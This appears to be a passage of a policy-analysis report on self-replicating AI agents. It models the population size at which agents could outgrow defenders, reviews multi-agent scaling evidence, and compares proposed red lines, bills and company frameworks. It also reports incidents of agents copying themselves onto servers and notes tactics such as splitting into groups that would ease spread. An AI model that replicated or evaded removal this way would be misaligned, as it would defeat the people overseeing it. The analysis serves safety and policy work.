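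Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect. A small population with a strong Allee effect shrinks until it disappears, for example because its scattered members rarely find mates, while one with a weak Allee effect only grows more slowly than a larger population. In 1932, Warder Clyde Allee and a colleague, Bowen, found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from ecology, deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecological models.

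### From 16 agents to 463

In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then

N_crit = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, so the success rate rises slowly, from 10% with 16 agents to 12% with 32, 18% with 256 and just over 20% with 512. In the laboratory's tests, which go up to 16 agents, every population would shrink, but a population of 500 of the same agents could grow.

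The threshold is very sensitive to β because β is in the exponent. The first row below is the published example, and the other rows use different numbers in the same formula.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.07 instead of 0.035 | 86 |
| β is 0.0175 instead of 0.035 | About 13,400 |
| The 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Defenders remove a quarter more agents, so growth requires 25% | About 2,900 |

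In the last row, a modest improvement in finding and removing agents raises the threshold sixfold, which is encouraging for defenders. Growth just above the threshold is also slow. With κ = 1, a population of 1,000 would grow by about 2% per attempt and one of 10,000 by about 8%.

Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers for illustration and describe their work as a toy theory. They do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

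### Changing the assumptions

The paper tests the assumption that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents, N. If agents partly duplicate each other's work, so that useful work grows as N^0.72, the threshold in the example rises to about 1,714. If a communication bottleneck limits total work, the threshold is about 550, but no population can grow once β is below about 0.026. If crowding makes additional agents counterproductive, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

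The remaining variations in this part come from reasoning about the model's equations, not from published findings. They use the same example, with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2 unless stated otherwise.

The model's most questionable assumption is that one success adds members in proportion to N. This is plausible if the agents discover a flaw in widely used software, because each of them can then use it on a different machine. It is much less plausible if they break into one company's servers, which have room for the same number of new agents however many took part. If a success adds a fixed number K, the equation becomes

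change in N per attempt = K × p(N) − μN

Gains cannot exceed K, but losses rise with N, so the population levels off near K/μ once attempts almost always succeed. With K = 100, that is 500 agents. At the lower success rates in the example, it would level off at about 73. This version has no takeoff, since a population of 16 agents would grow and one of 1,000 would shrink.

The share of agents lost may also rise with the size of the population, because more agents leave more traces. Suppose this share starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 agents. The population then grows only while it has between about 570 and 7,400 agents. If the share rises by one point for every 100 agents, the population doesn't grow at any size. A large group might instead lose a smaller share of its members, if its agents warn each other about defenders.

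A shortage of computing power could also limit growth. If there are 100,000 suitable machines and each success adds proportionally fewer agents as the machines fill up, the population stops growing at about 36,000 agents. With only 10,000 suitable machines, it never begins to grow. If suitable machines are as hard to find as Air and colleagues expect, growth may stop long before agents run out of computers in general.

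The model also tracks only averages, which can mislead when all the agents succeed or fail together. One success multiplies the population by 1.8, and one failure multiplies it by 0.8. At the threshold of 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds, but a population that has one success and four failures shrinks to about 341. The average stays close to 463 only because a few lucky populations become very large. For a typical population to grow, the chance of success has to be above 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 agents, or about 615 if gains and losses per attempt were a tenth as large. A population below the threshold can also cross it by luck. For example, 400 agents have about a 4% chance of two successes in a row, which would bring them to about 1,300.

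Most of the changes so far make growth harder, but dividing the agents into groups could make it much easier. Suppose 48 agents form three groups of 16, each with an independent 10% chance of finding a way in, and any group that succeeds tells the others. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%, which is enough for growth. The formula gives 48 agents only a 13% chance, because a β of 0.035 implies that adding agents would not prevent most failures. That assumption is reasonable if every group attacks the same well-defended target, but less so if each group can choose its own.

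### Do larger groups succeed more often?

Nobody has published success rates for adding members at different population sizes, so the evidence for p(N) comes from other tasks. On AISI's simulated networks, agents' progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens they used. OpenAI reported a similar pattern for mathematics problems, but did not make clear whether the extra computing power went to more agents or to longer runs.

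*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents directly. Groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch. No agent was in charge, so the agents claimed parts of the work themselves, posted their findings and merged their code. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. For one of them, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

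If these shares were probabilities of success, β would be about 0.026 for the five programs and 0.056 for pandoc, on either side of the value in the example. However, the shares count partial progress on a program, and a partly completed installation adds no agent. A large program is also easy to divide into parts, and nobody was trying to shut the programmers down while they worked.

The closest evidence from cybersecurity is in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which compares groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can demonstrate an attack on a flaw in complex software. One agent scored 71.2% and OpenAI's standard group of four scored 74.3%. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results at five levels of reasoning effort and found values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. In their example, these values would put the threshold from about 1,800 agents down to about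 90. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and OpenAI did not publish the number of trials or the margins of error, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data do not contradict their model.

Other experiments give reasons to doubt that success keeps rising. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. The effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis to a 70% decline on a planning task whose steps depended on each other. Breaking into a server and then installing a model is also a sequence of dependent steps, so β for replication could be close to zero or even negative. But each team had to share the computing budget of a single agent, whereas each new agent in the growth model brings its own computing power, so the comparison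 understates how well large populations would do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, did give larger teams more computing power. Even so, a single team's score fell as it grew from 64 to 100 agents on all four tasks tested at that size. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. This counts against a model in which all agents work on one attempt, but it is not reassuring, because agents could split into small teams and share the first success. In another comparison, which involved attacking a web browser, teams of ten averaged 5.4 points out of 16 and lone agents averaged 3.75.

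The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding agents mainly solves problems faster, while their ability to solve harder problems soon stops improving much. If so, β is small and the threshold may be out of reach. Greater speed could still lower the threshold, because μ measures how many agents drop out during one attempt. If cooperation halves the time an attempt takes, it roughly halves those losses. The success rate needed for growth in the example would then fall from 20% to about 10%, which the 16 agents already have.

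### The gap between tested and deployed populations

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved the problem in September 2026 had about 10,000 agents running at once. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and reached the solution 88 hours after the first of them started. Crawley and Tanaka contrast this with OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks, which cover groups of at most 16 agents. The Navier–Stokes group was about 600 times as large.

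A population of 10,000 agents is far above the threshold in their example, but if β is half as large, the threshold rises to 13,400. The fits to OpenAI's cybersecurity results vary by more than a factor of two, so they cannot show whether 10,000 agents would be above or below the threshold. The mathematics agents also worked in isolation and under monitoring, and none of their tasks required more agents. The model assumes that the agents are trying to multiply and estimates only whether they would succeed.

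Tests of small groups can also miss changes in what agents do. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Larger populations settled on one word more predictably, sometimes a word that their members disfavoured when asked alone. The population size at which the outcome became almost certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Choosing a word is very different from taking over a computer, but here too, researchers could not extrapolate from one population size to another.

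### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of cooperating agents in controlled environments and measure at each stage how well the population can attack computers. This would complement the limits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed on how fast capabilities advance. Because more capable agents lower the threshold, developers would have to estimate it again for each new model. They would also keep deployed populations below the estimate and make the results available for oversight.

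Red teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. Existing tests of agent groups mostly keep the number of agents fixed. In ecological red teaming, testers would study whether the population can grow. They would measure how p(N) rises with population size, how many agents each success adds, and how quickly defenders remove them.

These measurements would be expensive. To tell a β of 0.035 from one of 0.0175 using groups of 64 agents, testers would have to distinguish a success rate of 14.3% from one of 12.2%, which takes about 1,000 runs. With 10,000 agents, the rates are 28% and 20%, so testers would need only about 100 runs, but each would cost much more. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of its Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars". Even at $1 million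 a run, 100 runs would cost $100 million, although a cyber test might be much shorter. Testers could save money by recording how far each group gets, not only whether it succeeds.

A developer would also need to decide which agents to count. The model treats agents as one population only if they communicate, so 1,000 agents with a shared message board may be a larger population than a million customers' agents that never communicate. A cap on total sales would therefore be a poor form of population pacing, and limits on communication might work better. Pacing by developers would not restrain open-weight models that other people run. A laboratory also can't easily measure μ, because it depends on how quickly outside companies and cloud providers would find the agents.

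To test the threshold directly, researchers could start populations of different sizes on an isolated network, all running the same model, while defenders try to remove them. If the theory is right, small populations will die out and large ones will grow. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with the agents unable to communicate. If the large populations still grew, cooperation would not be the cause. It would be evidence against a threshold if success rates leveled off before reaching p_crit, if each success added a fixed number of agents, or if losses rose quickly with population size.

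If a threshold exists, defenders could stop a population without finding every agent. For example, if the threshold were 463, removing 540 agents from a population of 1,000 would leave too few, and the rest would tend to die out. Without a threshold, a population that could grow at all could grow back from a handful of survivors.

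## What hard limits have been proposed, and what would each forbid?

A hard limit forbids something outright, whatever the benefits. One example is a rule that no agent may copy itself without permission. This rule doesn't require developers to estimate a threshold, as they would have to do to keep a population of agents below one. In policy debates, people usually call a hard limit a red line when they want it to bind every developer or country.

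A behaviour limit forbids an act, as the law against burglary does. A locksmith can know how to open every door in the street without breaking that law. A capability limit forbids the ability itself, so if it covered opening locks, nobody could train as a locksmith. Other proposals restrict how far an agent may operate beyond human control, or stop companies from developing more advanced systems at all.

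### Being able to copy, and copying

In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forbids any system "able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

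The red lines on damaging cyberattacks and on deceiving designers or regulators also use the words "able to". The red line on power instead forbids a system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". An agent would therefore cross the line on copying just by being able to copy itself without permission, but one that could seize a data centre would not cross the line on power if it never tried to. The fifth line forbids systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

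Later proposals include limits on both capability and behaviour. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) launched with two partners in September 2025, gives as one example a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". In its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, calls for a moratorium on developing future systems that could escape human control. The moratorium would cover systems with "self-replication capabilities", with no exception for approved copying. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's expert councils, proposes a behaviour limit instead, under which AI systems "must not autonomously create copies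 of themselves".

On a literal reading, these rules treat the same agent differently.

| The agent | IDAIS: able to copy itself without approval and assistance | World Economic Forum: copies itself autonomously | Future of Life Institute: has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could copy itself without permission but never has | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Can copy itself only after a person unlocks that step | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
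| Starts extra copies under a general permission | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Copies itself against instructions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

General permissions are common in ordinary computing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the owner of the online service had agreed in advance that the agent could start more copies, but did not approve each one or help to make it. That may or may not count as "explicit" approval, and the Beijing wording also requires assistance.

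The same ambiguity underlies the dispute over whether agents have already crossed the red line. Pan and colleagues' agents had permission to replicate, so they broke no rule against unauthorised copying. But no lock or password would have stopped an agent without permission from doing the same. Pan and colleagues' claim that these systems had crossed the line is therefore reasonable if the line is a capability limit, but wrong if it is a behaviour limit.

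A capability limit must also specify how often an agent has to succeed to count as able. In Air and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to another server in a third of runs. It would not count as able to replicate if the threshold were success in at least half of attempts, but it would have a 98% chance of qualifying, or 1 − (2/3)^10, if one success in ten independent attempts were enough.

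An agent's abilities depend on its surroundings as well as its skill. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable than Qwen3.6-27B but normally has no access to its own weights. A developer could therefore comply with a limit on exact copies by securing the weights, without changing the model. Publishers of open-weight models don't have that option. The clause about new systems "of similar or greater abilities" closes only part of this gap. The Qwen model that Claude Opus 4.6 installed arguably fell outside the clause because it was much less able to repeat the process.

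### What makes a red line workable?

The World Economic Forum article proposes three criteria. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply everywhere. The article also says that compliance should take real engineering, beyond a simple filter on the system's output. It acknowledges that some of its nine examples fail these criteria, because whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows, and the law on defamation and discrimination varies between countries.

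They do not say how well self-replication meets the criteria. A worm that spreads through strangers' computers clearly meets the second one, but an agent that adds a server during a busy hour does not. One reader of the *Global Call* objected that the example would also cover evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary candidate solutions inside a program. Another replied that such copies are contained and easy to switch off, unlike programs that spread to other machines. A rule against agents setting up working copies of themselves on computers their owners do not control would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would allow a company to build up a very large population of agents on its own computers.

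The Forum defines a forbidden behaviour as something a system must not do even if a person asks for it. For example, an agent may not spy through a webcam, even if the footage would answer its user's legitimate question. The Forum contrasts this with limits on use, which bind people. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes the same division but describes behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which does not separate ability from behaviour. Its list of behaviours includes bans on developing certain systems, on deploying them and on releasing them without control. A developer could test a dangerous cyber agent in-house under a ban on uncontrolled release, but not under a ban on development.

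This matters for enforcement before any harm occurs. The Forum notes that regulators mostly punish misuse afterwards but can impose design requirements on a technology in advance. It suggests that before deployment, developers present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. IDAIS would likewise require developers to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines.

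### What has come of the international red lines?

The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Countries would then make access to their markets conditional on domestic rules that met a global standard, and an international audit would check whether the rules met it. The statement has no legal force, but later campaigns have borrowed its wording.

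The *Global Call* asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers envisage a binding treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would define more. But their timetable set a more modest goal for the end of the year than the call did, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them.

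The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists more than 300 prominent signatories and 90 organisations, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu). The signed text names no specific red line and the organisers say the campaign endorses none, so signing does not imply support for a ban on self-replication. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That could conflict with the campaign's example of a red line, depending on how much human authorisation the training involves.

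Governments had not reached an agreement of this kind by early December. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes. Four days before Trump announced the guardrails, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival, but did not call for slower development. Neither the guardrails nor the article sets out a prohibition that a system could be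 tested against.

### Limits on escaping human control

A limit on autonomy would restrict what an agent may do without human involvement, but not its skills. Mitchell and colleagues take the broadest position, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The *Global Call*'s narrower "termination principle" would ban the development of any system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control over it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 recommendations also include a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI systems.

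The AI Kill Switch Act would turn this idea into American law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents.

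According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut down the whole system. For less serious threats, regulators could choose a milder measure, such as throttling a model's capabilities.

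The fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its systems would take in about $1.4 million a day from them, less than even the lower maximum fine. The higher fine would matter more for the largest developers, which could be fined $600 million for ignoring a shutdown order for 30 days.

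These provisions require a company to be able to stop the systems it runs. They do not forbid an agent to copy itself or a company to build an agent that can. That requirement would have helped at Hugging Face, where the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, but a shutdown order to the developer would not stop a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's server.

### Bans on developing more advanced systems

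Other proposals try to prevent dangerous systems from being built. The most far-reaching is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at most or all intellectual tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe, so the treaty would stop progress without withdrawing existing agents.

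Such a treaty would limit self-replicating agents indirectly, by slowing the arrival of models that are better at breaking into computers and surviving there. The open-weight models that have already copied themselves in tests would remain in circulation, whereas a red line on self-replication applies to those models too.

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill also targets superintelligence. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

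#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the Senate) in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill combines a capability limit with a pause in development, although Sanders's office quotes him as wanting to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", which sounds like a limit on autonomy.

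According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the permanent ban covers systems that surpass human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, since a system need only match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. An AI that matched people at many tasks but surpassed them at few would be illegal under the summary's definition but not under the one Stan describes.

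The bill also forbids systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, that the bill lists six, and that one is enough to make a system illegal. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

- the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
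- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Self-replication is not one of these five. An agent that installed an altered version of itself might count as modifying its own functions, and a court might decide that replication "could lead to" superintelligence. But the bill's wording, as reported, is much clearer about hacking than about self-replication.

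All five are abilities, so the law could ban a system that has done nothing harmful. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The ban on possession could cover anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use.

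Some of the traits are also matters of degree. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. Reason points out that people could dispute whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

The pause, a separate provision, covers advanced AI systems, which the bill's summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit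 plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason reports that both reckless and intentional violations would be crimes. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

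Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans might support it. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

#### Permission before release

Other American proposals would let development continue but give outsiders power over which systems reach the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, written by Hamza Chaudhry and published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that can enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would also ban the most dangerous of these systems outright. Only the ban is a hard limit in the strict sense, since a system that passed the tests could still be used and deployed.

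Senate negotiators were working on a similar proposal in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions, so a company could comply and still release an agent that can copy itself, unless the government blocked it.

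Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would put the checks earlier, during development. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

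If a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days, and the waiting period delays the next one by its full length, the cycle would take 240 to 270 days and progress would slow by a quarter to a third. In practice the delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models while they waited. Casar's narrower bill would stop the same kind of research altogether until people had better control over it.

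### Replication as a warning sign

Laws and official guidance that mention self-replication mostly treat it as a risk to assess. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to models "making copies of themselves" in a recital, an explanatory passage before the binding articles. The articles require developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce such risks, and presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Sanders and Casar's pause has almost exactly the same trigger, but exceeding the European threshold brings extra duties instead of a halt. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, also lists self-replication among the ways AI might become uncontrollable. The framework is guidance and does not ban systems that can replicate.

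Several American bills take the same approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would set up a federal testing programme and require a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan would have to summarise test results on "self-replication capabilities", scheming and other behaviour. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, as described by Rep. Sherman's office, would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely.

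These bills would forbid far less than a red line would, but some of them would produce the agreed tests needed to enforce one. Nobody can enforce a limit on the ability to replicate without an agreed test of that ability, and the dispute over Pan and colleagues' results shows that the existing tests measure different things.

#### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. The *Global Call* objects that nothing prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high, or from setting none. The thresholds are also conditional, so a company that believes it has met the conditions can continue. The campaign quotes OpenAI's rule for models with critical cyber capability, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards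 and security controls. OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached the critical level, and it released the model in November 2026.

Replication used to be more prominent in these policies. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added others for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint on general autonomous skills. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing but does not automatically require stricter safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 revision made autonomous replication a research category rather than one of the tracked capabilities that trigger mandatory safeguards.

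The companies may still consider replication dangerous despite these changes. An agent needs several other abilities to replicate, including hacking and working autonomously for long periods, and the companies can set thresholds for those. But an agent that is only moderately good at each might be able to replicate without reaching any of those thresholds, whereas a threshold for replication itself would cover that case.

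In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models outgrew its safety procedures, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a critical public statement cited that decision in November. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful competitors, and supporters of international red lines want common rules to solve this problem.

### The proposals side by side

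| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance, and four other red lines | National regulators, with international audits | Scientists' statement from 2024, without legal force |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Whatever governments agree; one example is systems capable of unauthorised replication | A treaty body and national regulators | No agreement yet; deadline at the end of the month |
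| World Economic Forum list | Autonomous self-copying and eight other behaviours | Regulators, before and after deployment | Examples for discussion, which the authors do not endorse as law |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above a set scale, and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Draft from 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with any precursor trait; advanced development during a pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September 2026, not law |
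| AI Kill Switch Act | Running large commercial systems without the means to shut them down | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Use of certain systems without independent tests; the most dangerous systems altogether | US federal government | Published on 4 December 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release of models that the government blocks as unsafe | US federal government | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
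| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Development of superintelligence | UK government | Private member's bill, unlikely to pass |
| Amodei's plan | Training that the government blocks; using a much stronger model to build the next one before a wait | US government, with evaluators inside companies | Proposal from November 2026 |
| Company frameworks | Continuing past a danger threshold without the promised safeguards | The companies themselves | In use, and revised by each company at will |

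## Could hard limits be enforced, and would other limits work better?

Governments have so far treated self-replication mostly as a risk to assess, so there is no record of how well a ban on it could be enforced. Enforcement would require a definition of replication, a test for it, a way to detect breaches, and an authority with the power to act. A poor definition could outlaw ordinary software and still miss the agents the ban was meant to cover.

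### Three agents that make more agents

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to update an old program. The agent divides the work and starts five helper agents, which are new instances of the same closed model. They run through the programmer's account and stop when they finish. In one sense, the agent has copied itself without asking. But a sensible ban on self-copying would allow this, because no weights have moved to another computer and the programmer can stop all six agents at any time.

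In the second case, an owner runs an open-weight agent on a rented server and pays for it to copy itself to another one. A firm that needs more capacity might do the same. But if the owner also told every copy to make one more copy each day, there would be 1,024 agents after ten days. Renting chips for them would cost roughly $25,000 to $49,000 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. If the copies earned their own rent, the owner could lose track of them. The owner clearly approved the first copy but may not have approved the other 1,022.

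In the third case, an agent disobeys its owner by breaking into strangers' servers and installing a working copy of itself on each one. All the proposed bans are meant to prevent this.

The table applies the three wordings from the previous section and two others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a more technical definition in its tests that requires an agent to reproduce its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in. The last row is a simple consent rule, which resembles the law of trespass.

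| What the rule forbids | Coding agent's helpers | Owner pays for copies | Agent spreads without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to copy itself without human approval and assistance (IDAIS) | Forbidden, wrongly, if a new instance counts as a copy | Forbidden, unless a lock prevents unapproved copying | Forbidden before any spread occurs |
| Having self-replication capabilities (Future of Life Institute) | Forbidden, wrongly, if a new instance counts as a copy | Forbidden | Forbidden before any spread occurs |
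| Autonomously creating copies of itself (World Economic Forum) | Forbidden, wrongly, if a new instance counts as a copy | First copy probably allowed, later ones unclear | Forbidden, unless the agent installs a different model |
| Copying weights, code and software environment to other machines without human supervision (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*) | Allowed | Depends on how closely the owner supervises | Forbidden only if the copy is complete |
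| Setting up any agent on a computer without its owner's permission | Allowed | Allowed, even with 1,024 agents | Forbidden, whichever model the agent installs |

If starting an instance counts as copying, the first three rules forbid agents from starting helpers, which is a routine way of working. If only moving the weights counts, the rules allow helpers but also some dangerous agents. An agent could spread by using stolen access keys, without moving any weights, or by installing a different model on each server, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with a Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests. The consent rule covers installing a different model and arguably using stolen keys, since the developer never agreed to let a thief use its servers.

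However, the consent rule does not restrict the 1,024 agents, because the owner rents every server legally. Restricting them would take another rule, such as one requiring owners to set a maximum number of copies in advance and remain able to stop them all.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal, which would regulate replication instead of banning it. Its definition of replication includes creating helper agents with different functions as well as exact copies. Agents replicate too fast for a person to decide each time, so the organisation that deploys them would write a replication policy in advance, and that policy would have to meet a legal minimum. Every new agent would get an entry in a register. Software would block regulated transactions by unregistered agents, and the person or company responsible for an unregistered agent could be liable for whatever it did.

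Under this scheme, the programmer's helpers would register automatically and the owner's agents could multiply up to the number in the policy. But an agent that runs an open-weight model on a hacked server can leave out the gate. Registration would restrain such an agent only if banks, cloud companies and other services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

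Air and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability to replicate (whether it would succeed if it tried) from its propensity (whether it tries). A capability limit requires testing whether the agent can replicate, while a behaviour limit requires testing whether it tries to.

Running the tests is cheap for small open-weight models. An agent that breaks a rule in one run out of 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a breach. If each run takes 30 to 60 minutes and uses two chips, one for the agent and one for its target, 3,000 runs would cost about $3,000 to $12,000 at Air and colleagues' prices. Building realistic targets would cost more.

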